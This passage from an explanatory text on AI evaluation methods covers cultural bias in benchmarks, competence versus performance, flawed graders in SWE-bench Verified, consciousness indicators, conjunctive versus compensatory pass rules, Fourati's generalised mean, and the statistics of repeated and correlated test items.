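Question formats could also define the groups. Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, warns that AI systems can get a question wrong because of a format change that a person would not notice. In one experiment, an accidental blank space at the end of a line made GPT-3, a language model from 2020, fail a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. Newer models may handle such changes better, which an evaluator can check by comparing results with and without them.

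The method needs many test-takers, and there are far fewer AI models than students. Suppose 80% of the models in one group and 50% in the other answer a question correctly. With a hundred models in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is about 2.1 to 7.5, which is good evidence of a difference. With ten in each group, the interval is about 0.6 to 29, so the question might not favour either group. These intervals are too narrow if several of the models are versions of one another, because such models tend to make the same mistakes.

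The method can detect a question that is more unfair to one group than the other questions are, but not a battery whose questions are all equally unfair to that group. In that case, the group's total scores fall too, so matching on total scores hides the unfairness.

A large odds ratio also doesn't prove that a question is unfair. A question about English spelling, for example, should be harder for models trained mainly on Chinese. Whether it belongs in the battery depends on whether the battery is supposed to measure English.

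### Audits of cultural content

People can also read the questions and mark those that depend on a culture. In 2024, Singh, Romanou and colleagues did this for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects that developers had long used to compare language models. They judged that 28% of the questions they examined required culturally sensitive knowledge. Among questions that required knowledge of geography, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. The team also released Global-MMLU, a version in 42 languages that lets evaluators score the culturally sensitive questions separately.

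They found that models ranked differently on the culturally sensitive questions than on the whole test. Those questions can also decide which model ranks first overall. In an invented example where they make up 28% of the test, one model gets 90% of the neutral questions and 60% of the culturally sensitive ones right, while another gets 84% and 80%. The second model wins overall, 82.9% to 81.6%, though the first does better on the neutral questions, which make up nearly three-quarters of the test.

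MMLU is no longer hard for the strongest models, so the 2024 audit is now mostly useful as a method and a warning. In 2025, Chang, Arnett and colleagues went further with Global PIQA, named after PIQA, one of the AGI definition's two commonsense tests. Contributors wrote new questions in 116 language varieties instead of only translating an English test. More than half of the questions refer to local foods, customs or other cultural details.

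The best models did well on average, but accuracy was as much as 37 percentage points lower in some languages with little training text. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A system could therefore meet the AGI definition's pass mark for commonsense in English and do little better than guessing on questions about everyday life in another language. A model might score lower because it misunderstood the language or because it did not know the custom. An evaluator could begin to separate these causes by testing the same customs in English.

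*InclusionMed* (2026) shows that local content can remain even when people set out to be inclusive. The project aimed to choose medical benchmarks that reflect health needs around the world. Its organisers started with 388 candidates and applied six criteria, including whether a benchmark would broaden the collection, for example by adding languages, regions or populations. They ended up with four public benchmarks and one of their own, each worth 20% of an overall score.

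The only benchmark for healthcare administrators has 75 cases about American healthcare operations, such as getting an insurer's approval before treatment. Another benchmark has 312 diagnostic cases adapted from the records of Massachusetts General Hospital. At least 40% of the overall score therefore comes from American material. The organisers tried a version of XLingHealth, a benchmark for comparing health answers across languages, but excluded it because models' scores were too close to the maximum.

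This exclusion was reasonable for an index meant to separate strong models, since a test that nearly every model passes does little to rank them. But a hospital may still want that test, because it needs to know that its chosen model passes. *InclusionMed* publishes a grid of the roles and abilities that its benchmarks cover, with the gaps marked. The grid has no rows or columns for language or country, so readers cannot see gaps in the coverage of either.

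### Keeping, translating or removing local items

Items specific to one culture or language are appropriate when the evaluation has a local purpose. An American insurer should test an assistant on American approval rules, and a London newspaper should require good English, because a system that lacks this local knowledge is less suitable for the work.

But the reply only supports a claim about that purpose, so the insurer's results would be little evidence about a clinic in Nairobi. The reply is also a weak defence of the English usage item in the AGI definition, which is meant to compare a system with a well-educated adult, who need not write English. Hendrycks and colleagues could keep the item and say they are defining AGI for English speakers, or widen it to the correct use of any one major language.

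Evaluators often translate a test that is in the wrong language, and this works well for some questions. "Does making a sandwich take longer than baking bread?" means much the same in any language whose speakers are familiar with sandwiches. The question about the American president still tests knowledge of the United States when it is asked in Swahili. Some questions can't be translated at all, such as one that asks for the number of times the letter "r" appears in "raspberry", which doesn't work with the Japanese word, or any question that tests English spelling.

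The evaluator could also replace the content, for example by asking about the president of Kenya instead. That keeps the purpose of the question but may change its difficulty, because text about American presidents is far more common on the internet. A model that answers the American question and fails the Kenyan one may have uneven knowledge, which is useful to know, but the evaluator can no longer simply compare scores between languages. Differential item functioning analysis can help if the versions share enough other questions to match models of similar ability.

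Removing every local item from MMLU would cut about 28% of the questions, including many about law and history. The remaining test would be a fairer comparison of general reasoning but a worse predictor of whether an assistant can help a tenant with an eviction notice, since the answer depends on the law where the tenant lives.

A list of only culturally neutral items can also favour the cultures that are already best served. Nearly every model would do well on shared school mathematics, and the results would no longer show the differences that matter to a Swahili speaker asking about a local food or custom. Global PIQA avoids this by adding local questions for many places instead of removing all local questions.

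Behaviour is harder to handle than knowledge because adding questions does not settle whose preferences should count. If the school's families disagree about how bluntly a tutor should correct a child, the school can test whether the assistant becomes gentler or more direct when a teacher asks. The assistant passes if it can do both, and each teacher can choose the style.

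## When a missing behaviour is scored as a missing ability

A tutor may be able to correct a student directly but prefer to hint. If an evaluator marks it as unable to correct directly, the result is a false failure, meaning a failing mark for a system that has the ability.

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, the underlying ability or knowledge, from *performance*, which is how much of it someone shows on a particular task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky's work in 1965. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied it to AI in a 2020 paper, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, he argued that people and machines often take a test under different conditions, so their scores may not reflect their competence.

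The faulty inference usually has an unstated first premise:

1. A system with the ability would show the behaviour on this test.
2. This system did not show the behaviour.
3. Therefore, it lacks the ability.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is often false. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failing a task always means lacking the competence. The first Kpelle memory experiment could easily have led to the same mistake.

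Psychologists have argued for decades about a similar case in babies. Jean Piaget noticed that babies younger than about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and he concluded that they do not understand that the toy still exists. Many later psychologists think babies understand it much earlier, but may forget to search or be unable to coordinate the movements needed to lift the cloth and grasp the toy. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell retells the case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her 2025 lecture at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

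### Five explanations of a blank or failed item

A blank or failed item has at least five possible explanations. The table gives an example of each from the school's tutoring battery.

| Explanation | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The ability is absent | The assistant cannot find mistakes in algebra | Remove the other obstacles and see whether it still fails |
| The test gave no occasion for the behaviour | The school counts how often the assistant confirms a correct answer, but every conversation stops after an error | Add conversations in which the student is right |
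| The system lacked the input channel | The student's working is a photograph, and the assistant reads only text | Type out the working |
| The test made extra demands | The assistant must give the line number of the mistake, and it miscounts the lines | Let it quote the line |
| The grader rejected a correct answer | The assistant quotes the faulty line, but the grader accepts only a number | Ask a teacher to read the rejected replies |

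When a test gives a system no chance to show a behaviour, the evaluator should mark the item "not covered" instead of "fail". For example, a self-driving car that has only driven on clear days has neither succeeded nor failed at driving in fog.

Each explanation in this table leads to a testable prediction, so developers can't simply use the table to excuse every failure. Kozzy Voudouris, writing for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, makes a similar point about success, using a cat that the naturalist George Romanes described in 1892. The cat opened a latched door by hanging from the handle, pressing the latch and pushing with her hind legs. If she understood the mechanism, she could probably open doors with slightly different designs, but if she had learned by trial and error, she probably couldn't.

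Evaluators can investigate failures in the same way. If an assistant fails only because it miscounts lines, it should succeed when it can quote them instead. Voudouris also describes a statistical method that estimates several abilities from performance in varied conditions, such as a car's ability to handle fog and bends. If the car manages sharp bends in clear weather but drifts off straight roads in fog, its problem is probably the fog.

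### Missing input channels

GPT-4 scored zero for auditory processing in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. They explain that it "had no audio processing capabilities", so an evaluator could not play it a rhythm to repeat. They also report that it could not perceive or generate images. It scored zero in the hearing and vision domains and on the auditory, visual and cross-modal parts of working memory. Together these are worth 28 points, more than a third of the 73 it missed.

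This may seem unfair in a definition meant to measure the mind and not its sensors, but a language model that has not learned to interpret sound lacks the ability as well as the input channel. Models usually learn this by training on recordings, and connecting a microphone to a model without that training would not let it hear. Someone wearing earplugs would also fail to repeat a rhythm, but we would not conclude that they had no sense of rhythm, because they can hear as soon as the earplugs come out.

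A system that cannot hear should score zero on an item that requires hearing. The AGI definition describes phonetic coding as the ability "to hear phonemes distinctly" (phonemes are the sounds that make up words), and such a system lacks that ability. Zero is also right when the claim is about what the system can do now. A company that needs software to answer its telephone has no use for a model that cannot process speech, even if the model would do well with written transcripts.

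Zero is the wrong score when sound only delivers a question about something else. If an evaluator plays a recorded logic puzzle to a model that accepts only text, the lack of an answer is not evidence about how well the model reasons. An evaluator can test even some phonetic coding without sound, by typing a question such as "Do 'tref' and 'gref' rhyme?" Correct answers to such questions are evidence of some knowledge of how English sounds, though the model still deserves zero for hearing.

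A well-educated adult would not necessarily score 100%. A deaf adult, for example, can be very well educated and still lose most of the points for auditory processing. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested dimension, which is more than a college degree implies. A system that scores zero for hearing cannot reach 100%, but that zero does not show that it reasons less well than an educated adult.

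### Extra demands

An evaluator who wants to know whether a small language model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones might ask it, "Is this sentence grammatical?" To pass, the model has to know the grammar, but it also has to understand the question and answer in the expected form.

An evaluator can also test a language model's grammar without asking it for a judgement. The model assigns probabilities to strings of words, so the evaluator can check whether it gives "The keys are on the table" a higher probability than "The keys is on the table". Mitchell describes a 2024 study by Hu and Frank in which several fairly small models appeared to know the grammar when tested this way but did poorly when asked for a judgement.

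The same approach can help with tests of theory of mind. In one story Voudouris recounts, a character sees a bag labelled "chocolate" but cannot see that it contains popcorn. To pass, the model has to output that she believes there is chocolate inside. A base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, may be unable to answer in the required format. *Agentic Large Language Models*, citing a 2026 study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, says such a model may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different endings.

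Mitchell gives an example from her group's work on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid becomes another. When the group showed the puzzles to o3, Claude and Gemini as images, the models did badly, but sometimes a model stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it because of an unrelated visual problem, such as misjudging the grid's size. A grader who checked only the finished grid would have recorded a failure of abstract reasoning.

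One objection is that extra demands explain why humans fail but not why language models do, since models presumably do not get nervous in exams. Millière and Rathkopf reply that anyone explaining how a system does something focuses on some causes and assumes that others are in place. Someone explaining how a model adds two numbers, for example, might assume that it reads the digits correctly. If it misreads a digit, it will give the wrong answer even though it can add.

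The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that researchers disagree about whether people and models should take identical tests or tests suited to how each processes information. Identical tests can be harder for a base model, which has had none of an adult's years of practice at following written instructions, even though they look fairer. But people cannot take a test based on a model's internal probabilities, which makes direct comparison difficult.

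The choice between measuring a model's probabilities and asking for its judgement should depend on the claim being tested. Good probabilities are evidence that a model has learned English grammar, but poor evidence that it can help someone correct an essay, because the user will ask for a judgement and get a bad one.

### Correct answers that the grader rejects

SWE-bench Verified provides a clear example of false failures. Its 500 programming problems come from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, then writes a fix. The fix is accepted only if it passes every automatic test in a set that the model does not see.

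In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault that an engineer flagged.

OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems, or 82 of them, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Its more detailed breakdown is slightly more cautious:

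- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details of one particular solution.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description never mentioned.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults in the tests or the description.

One of the narrow tests came from a problem about drawing diagrams of Python programs. The original programmer had written a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests imported it by name. That name was not in the problem description, so a model could fix the fault completely and still fail because it had called its function something else.

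One of the wide tests came from a change that fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function, but the benchmark's description covered only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 often failed them. Problems that reject correct answers are more likely to be in that group. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of all 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362, but o3 solved those consistently, so their tests probably reject fewer correct answers.

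OpenAI gives 80.9% as the best result at the time, which leaves about 95 failures, so even 82 faulty problems (16.4%) is a lot. The audit does not show how many of the failures were on faulty problems, but a reader should not treat all 95 as limits of the model. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI has some interest in finding that its models failed because of bad tests. But it published the two examples above, so other programmers can check them, and it reported evidence that made its models look worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model mentioned that this parameter had probably been added in a certain version of the software, which suggests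 that it remembered the published change.

A test that rejects correct answers can make passes misleading as well as failures. A good programmer who has never seen the original fix will fail, but a model that has memorised it may pass, so the score partly measures memory of the benchmark.

### Reaching the result by another route

Evaluators sometimes give no credit for a right result because of how the system reached it. Hendrycks and colleagues do this in tests of memory, where they rule out external search, one of their "capability contortions".

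Hendrycks and colleagues argue that search hides two weaknesses. The model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training, so it makes facts up when it can't look them up. More seriously, it has no lasting memory of its own experiences that it can update. Searching the internet will not help an assistant remember what a user told it last Tuesday. Search can also cover private documents, but they consider retrieving facts from a database a poor substitute for memory that is integrated with the rest of the system.

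They make a similar case against keeping everything in a long context window. This takes a lot of compute, can overload the model's attention and, in their view, does not scale to tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated information. They instead suggest a memory module that continually adjusts the model's parameters as it gains experience.

One reason to count other ways of getting a result is that people use them too. A doctor who checks a dose in a reference book is usually a better doctor for it. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind* that a notebook can be part of someone's memory if he always carries it, readily consults it and trusts what is written in it. An AI system with a well-kept file of notes might count as remembering for similar reasons.

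Evaluators can also mistake the human way of doing something for the only way. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, distinguish mechanisms that are necessary for a visual task from those that are only sufficient. Their results suggest that feedback mechanisms might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks that earlier researchers thought required them. A checklist that required feedback would then fail systems that could do the task without it. Millière and Rathkopf count dismissing systems for this kind of reason as another form of anthropocentric bias.

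But an unusual route to a correct answer can also be a sign that the success will not carry over to new cases. Mitchell's group gave models the ConceptARC puzzles as text, with numbers in place of colours, and asked for the rule behind each answer. When the models produced a correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Gemini based its rule on the numbers that stood for the colours, which fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer to the test question.

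The dispute over search and notes depends partly on what the AGI definition is meant to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by how versatile and proficient a system is, which suggests judging it by its results. But they also say they want to know whether AI systems have the underlying abilities that people have, and to avoid tasks that a system could solve by compensating for a weakness. On that reading, the item also tests how a system gets its result, so a system that relied on notes would not pass even if the notes were perfect.

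If only results matter, evaluators can test most of the objections to other ways of remembering. They can increase the amount to remember, wait several weeks and record the cost. Internet search would still fail the question about which fictional person was a botanist, because the answer is not on the internet, but a file of notes might pass. If the file kept working under these conditions, the objection that it does not scale would be wrong for that system. The only remaining reason to refuse the mark would be that the item requires a particular kind of memory.

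The school has an easier decision. If its assistant remembers a student's usual mistakes by reading a file, that is good enough for tutoring, provided the file will be available in real lessons.

### Requirements and indicators

The significance of a missing behaviour depends on whether the list item is a requirement or an indicator. A requirement must be present for the claim to be true. The presence or absence of an indicator changes how likely the claim is. Infection with the influenza virus is a requirement for having flu, while a fever is an indicator, since some people with flu have no fever and many people with a fever do not have flu.

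In 2023, Butlin, Long and colleagues used neuroscientific theories to draw up a well-known list of 14 properties that would make an AI system more likely to be conscious, meaning that it has subjective experiences. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, report that the 2023 study found no existing system with more than a few of them. Each missing property may lower our confidence that a system is conscious, and some should lower it more than others, but a system with only three of the 14 has not failed a test of consciousness.

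Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, show how to put numbers on this. They describe each indicator by a likelihood ratio:

P(indicator present | system conscious) / P(indicator present | system not conscious).

They apply this separately to several theories about what consciousness depends on. If the ratio is above 1, finding the indicator raises the probability of consciousness. A corresponding ratio shows how much to lower the probability when the indicator is missing.

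If the measurement cannot work on the system, Chandaria and colleagues set the ratio to 1, so the probability stays the same. For example, a test for pain might check whether an animal pulls its leg away from something hot. A chatbot has no leg, so its failure to do this is not evidence either way.

The paper that proposes the 14 indicators of consciousness treats necessary conditions separately. Some researchers think that only living things can be conscious. If they are right, a computer program with every other property on the list would still not be conscious. The 14 indicators rest on the opposite assumption, that the right computations are enough. Whether an entry is a requirement can therefore depend on a theory that the list does not test.

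People can also attach practical rules to indicators. In *When Should We Protect AI?*, Mikeda (2026) sets levels of evidence at which a developer acquires duties. She judges that Replika, a companion chatbot, reaches the first level for "self-narrative" because it remembers earlier conversations. Under her framework, developers should then consider the system's continuity when they update it. Reaching that level is a requirement for the duty to apply, but not for the system to be conscious.

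The AGI definition treats its items as requirements, because a system must score 100% to qualify. GPT-5's zero for rhythm therefore rules it out, even though rhythm is worth only one point. If we read the items as indicators of general intelligence instead, that zero would be very weak evidence that GPT-5 lacks it, since plenty of intelligent people cannot keep a beat.

### How much a failed item should change our minds

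Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a failure should lower our confidence that a system has an ability. Suppose that, before the test, we think there is a 50% chance that an assistant can find mistakes in algebra. The test is full of obstacles, so an assistant with the ability fails it 40% of the time. An assistant without the ability fails 95% of the time and otherwise gets lucky. After a failure,

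P(ability | fail) = (0.40 × 0.50) / (0.40 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.50) ≈ 0.30.

In a hypothetical group of 200 assistants, half can find mistakes. Of the 100 with this ability, 40 fail, as do 95 of the 100 without it. Failure is evidence that the ability is absent, but an evaluator who wrote "cannot find mistakes" for all 135 failures would be wrong about 40 of them, or about 30%.

The result depends heavily on how often a capable system fails the test. Each row of the table starts from the same 50%.

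| Test | Failure rate with the ability | Failure rate without it | Chance of the ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No occasion for the behaviour | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Many obstacles | 40% | 95% | 30% |
| Few obstacles | 5% | 95% | 5% |

A pass on the test with many obstacles is stronger evidence than a failure. An assistant with the ability passes 60% of the time, and one without it passes only 5% of the time, so a pass raises the probability that an assistant has the ability from 50% to about 92%. A single success can therefore outweigh several failures, as long as the evaluator has ruled out luck, leaked answers and other shortcuts.

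After a failure, an evaluator would learn more by changing the format than by repeating the test. If two failures were independent, they would lower the probability that the assistant has the ability from 50% to 30% and then to about 15%. But if the assistant failed the first time because it miscounts lines, it will probably miscount them again, and the second failure will add little evidence.

The starting probability matters too. If the assistant has already found mistakes in hundreds of real lessons, we might start at 90%, and the same failure would lower the probability only to about 79%. If we had started at 10%, the probability would fall to between 4% and 5%.

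The hardest number to find is the failure rate for systems that have the ability. The school could ask experienced teachers to reply to the same hundred conversations and count how many of their replies its grader fails. This would be a good way to catch a grader that rejects correct answers, but Chandaria and colleagues warn that figures calibrated on people do not automatically apply to very different systems. Teachers rarely miscount the lines of a short exercise, so their failure rate could be far too low an estimate for an assistant that often does.

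## What it takes to pass every item

The pass rule combines the results on separate items into one verdict. It determines whether a strong result on one item can make up for a weak result on another. It also determines how much ordinary testing errors affect the verdict. When a system must pass every item, an error on any one of them can make it fail.

### Choosing a pass rule

*The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) calls a pass/fail rule *conjunctive* if candidates must pass every part of an exam, and *compensatory* if they only need a high enough total or average. Examiners can also combine the two, for example by requiring a good average and a minimum score on certain parts.

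Whether someone passes an assessment can depend more on the pass rule than on their performance. Toale, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, tested 13 surgical trainees at eight stations, most of them simulated operations. Nine trainees passed on their total score, and the same nine passed when they also had to pass at least half of the stations. Only one trainee passed all eight, so requiring that would have failed at least six of the seven most experienced trainees.

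Requiring a pass on every item makes sense when each item is necessary and nothing else can replace it. An assistant that explains medicines clearly but ignores patients' allergies is unsafe. In healthcare education, teachers often believe strongly that students should pass each exam paper, according to *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals*, although averaged scores tend to be more reliable.

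Averages are more reliable than a rule that every item must pass, because errors on different questions partly cancel out. They work well when the items are imperfect measures of one skill, such as ten algebra questions, or when a buyer wants to rank products rather than approve or reject them.

When a list has a few critical items among many useful ones, it makes sense to set a strict requirement for the critical items and a looser one for the rest. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a Nigerian course on fitting hormonal contraceptive devices, which used a 62-step checklist. Trainees had to perform every critical step correctly and at least 80% of the others. The school could treat its tutoring list the same way, with a firm minimum score for withholding the answer and a required average across the other five items.

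A battery can also have different scoring rules at different levels. The clinical skills exam that Onishi (2018) describes, once part of US medical licensing, required a pass on each component but averaged scores within one of them. The AGI definition similarly averages scores across domains but counts a system as AGI only if it gets full marks on everything.

### Fourati's measure

An average can hide a very low score, such as GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage. Reynolds's weights do not solve this, because high scores can still make up for low ones. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead changes the type of average. For *n* domains with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, his generalised mean is

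[(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*]^(1/*p*).

The number *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Take a system that scores 100 in one domain and 25 in another:

- At *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary arithmetic mean, 62.5.
- At *p* = 0, the formula would divide by zero, so Fourati uses the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the scores multiplied together. Here it is √(100 × 25), or 50.
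- At *p* = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, 40, which low scores pull down further.
- As *p* approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, 25.

Fourati also proposes a combined measure that averages the results for all values of *p* between −1 and 1. He argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, since a severe weakness in one can limit what a system does with the others.

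He applied this to the earlier version of GPT-5's domain scores, in which working memory was 50 instead of 40 and the arithmetic mean was 58%. The geometric mean was 16% and the combined measure was 24%.

These two lower figures depend heavily on how Fourati handles scores of zero. A geometric mean multiplies scores together, so one zero among the ten domains would make it zero. Fourati avoids this by raising any score below 0.000001 to that floor, which he suggests can represent the smallest ability a test could detect.

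His formula puts scores on a scale from 0 to 100, but his published 16% only comes out on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, GPT-5's nine other scores multiply to 0.009072, so the geometric mean is

(0.009072 × 0.000001)^(1/10) ≈ 0.157.

The same floor on the 0–100 scale would give a result of about 10%. The table keeps the 0–1 scale and shows the result with a floor of 0.01, which is equivalent to a memory storage score of 1%.

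| Measure | GPT-5 with a floor of 0.000001 | GPT-5 with a floor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 58% | 58% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 16% | 39% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 9% |
| Lowest score (*p* → −∞) | 0% | 1% |
| Combined measure | 24% | 36% |

The first column matches Fourati's published figures, which do not include the lowest score. The second column uses the same test results, but its geometric mean is more than twice as high. A test on a ten-point domain is far too coarse to distinguish a true score of 1% from one of 0.0001%, so testing GPT-5 more carefully on it could not show which floor to use.

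The floor also distorts the value of progress. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 0 to 1%, its geometric mean would rise from 16% to 39%. A further rise to 30% would make a much bigger difference to users, but it would raise the mean only to 55%.

Fourati notes that the combined measure is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests can be similar by coincidence, and a floor of 0.01 would have raised the combined measure to 36%.

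The method is more dependable when no score is close to zero. Fourati also applied it to 17 benchmarks on which Gemini 3 Pro's lowest score was 23.4%. The model's arithmetic mean was about 72%, and its combined measure was 67%. The floor affected neither figure, so the difference between them reflects how uneven the model's scores were.

When a profile contains a zero, it is clearer to publish the average next to the lowest score, or to set a minimum for each domain. A regulator could require an average of at least 50% and a score of at least 20% in every domain. GPT-5 would meet the first condition but fail the second.

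### How a good system fails

Suppose a battery has 20 items, and an adequate system passes each one 95% of the time. The other 5% are accidents, such as an unlucky slip or a grader's mistake. If the items are independent, so that failing one makes failing another neither more nor less likely, the chance of a full pass is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

This adequate system would fail the battery nearly two-thirds of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing all 20 items, it would need to pass each one about 99.7% of the time.

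The problem gets worse as the list gets longer. The ten domains of the AGI definition contain 47 narrow abilities. If errors were independent, a system that had all 47 abilities and passed each test 99% of the time would pass every test only about 62% of the time.

The school's rule, at least 90 good replies out of 100 on each of six items, has the same weakness. An assistant that gives good replies 92% of the time on every item exceeds the required standard, but it has only an 82% chance of reaching 90 in any set of 100. Its chance of reaching 90 on all six items is about 31%. With a thousand conversations per item and a pass mark of 900, luck would matter less, and the same assistant would pass all six about 94% of the time.

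An evaluator can also allow a few failed items. The table compares an adequate system that passes each of 20 independent items 95% of the time with a weaker one that passes each 70% of the time.

| Rule | Adequate system passes | Weaker system passes |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 items | 36% | 0.08% |
| At least 19 | 74% | 0.8% |
| At least 18 | 92% | 3.5% |

Allowing two failures makes the battery much fairer to the adequate system and only slightly easier for the weaker one. But if any of the 20 items could be essential, the evaluator should instead test each item more thoroughly, so that an adequate system rarely fails one by accident.

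Möltner and colleagues estimated these errors for a real exam at Heidelberg University, in which 147 medical students took two written papers and a practical test and had to pass all three. Each part was fairly reliable. The researchers used a statistical model to separate students' true levels from luck on the day, and estimated that 3.5% of adequate students would fail and 17% of inadequate students would pass.

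Nearly all the students were adequate, so the 3.5% matters more than it appears to. According to the model, only 36% of those who failed were truly below the standard.

### Keeping the best attempt

Retries produce the opposite error. Suppose a weak system passes each of ten independent items 30% of the time. If it gets one attempt at each, its chance of a full pass is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. Now let it try each item five times and keep its best result. It fails an item only if all five attempts fail, so

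chance of passing one item = 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83
chance of passing all ten = 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.16.

The system is no better than before, but its chance of a full pass has risen to about 16%. Much of the increase comes from keeping the best result for each item. If the system had to pass all ten items in the same run, its chance of doing so at least once in five runs would be only about 3 in 100,000.

Heidelberg's students could retake each part twice. Möltner and colleagues estimated that if students learned nothing between attempts, more than half of the inadequate ones would eventually pass all three parts, while only about 0.2% of the adequate ones would still fail. Retakes therefore protect adequate students but also let more inadequate ones pass.

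AI researchers have two standard ways to score repeated attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that they all do. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *s*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ
pass^k = *s*ᵏ.

*τ-bench* (2024), which introduced the customer service benchmark, proposed pass^k because customers need an agent that works consistently. Pass@k suits work that someone can easily check before using it. For example, a programmer can generate five versions of a program, run automatic tests on each, and keep one that passes. But if an agent wrongly cancels a customer's flight, succeeding on four other attempts doesn't help that customer.

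An AI model may succeed at many tasks at least once but at far fewer every time it tries. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. An attempt succeeded only if it passed every check on the final records and, for some tasks, on the agent's reply. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks but all 20 times on only 10.93%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest single-attempt success rate, 66.50%, and succeeded all 20 times on 47.53% of the tasks.

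A report that a model "passed" means little unless it states the number of attempts and the rule for combining their results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many papers give only a single-attempt score, often computed from just one run, and rarely state how many runs they used.

An evaluator estimating consistency from a small number of runs might see 15 successes in 20 attempts and put the chance of five successes in a row at 0.75⁵, or 24%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average. The *τ-bench* method instead uses the share of all possible groups of five attempts that contain only successes, which here is 3,003 of 15,504, or about 19%.

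Some graders give each attempt a score instead of a pass or fail, so results also depend on the pass mark. Ye and colleagues ranked models by how often they passed all three attempts, using a pass mark of 0.75 out of 1. Moving the mark to 0.70 or 0.80 changed the ranking only slightly. At 0.90, about one in eight pairs of models swapped places.

### When the items are correlated

Multiplying the chances of passing each item gives the chance of passing them all only if the items are independent. One cause often affects several items. For example, a model that misreads a student's handwriting may fail the items on recognising the mistake, finding it and giving useful guidance.

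The adequate system described earlier passes each of 20 items 95% of the time. If its failures are independent, it passes every item on about 36% of runs. If they always occur together, it fails everything on 5% of runs and passes everything on the other 95%. If they never coincide, every run could contain exactly one failure, and the system would never pass every item.

A more realistic case lies between these extremes. Suppose a faulty connection affects one run in ten, and the system passes each item 99% of the time on normal runs and 59% of the time on faulty ones. Its average pass rate per item is still 95%, and it would pass all 20 items on about 74% of runs.

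Positive correlation between items also helps weak systems. If the items were independent, a system that passes each of ten items 30% of the time would get a full pass on about 6 in a million first attempts. That rate could rise as high as 30% if the system always passed or failed all ten together. A full pass is therefore weaker evidence when the items share a cause of success, such as a leaked answer file.

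Retries can be correlated too. If a system always fails the same items because it lacks the ability, five attempts are no better than one. The results of Li, Ko and colleagues reflect both luck and stable differences between tasks. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on only about 0.03% of tasks. It did so on nearly half, so it must have been almost certain to succeed on many tasks and much less likely to succeed on others.

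An evaluator can run the whole battery many times and count the full passes instead of guessing at the correlations between items. These runs also reveal failures that tend to occur together, which separate pass rates for each item would not show.

### What a perfect record leaves open

A system that never fails during testing may still fail later. After 100 independent trials with no failures, an evaluator can rule out failure rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates, because a system that fails 3% of the time has only about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of passing all 100 trials.

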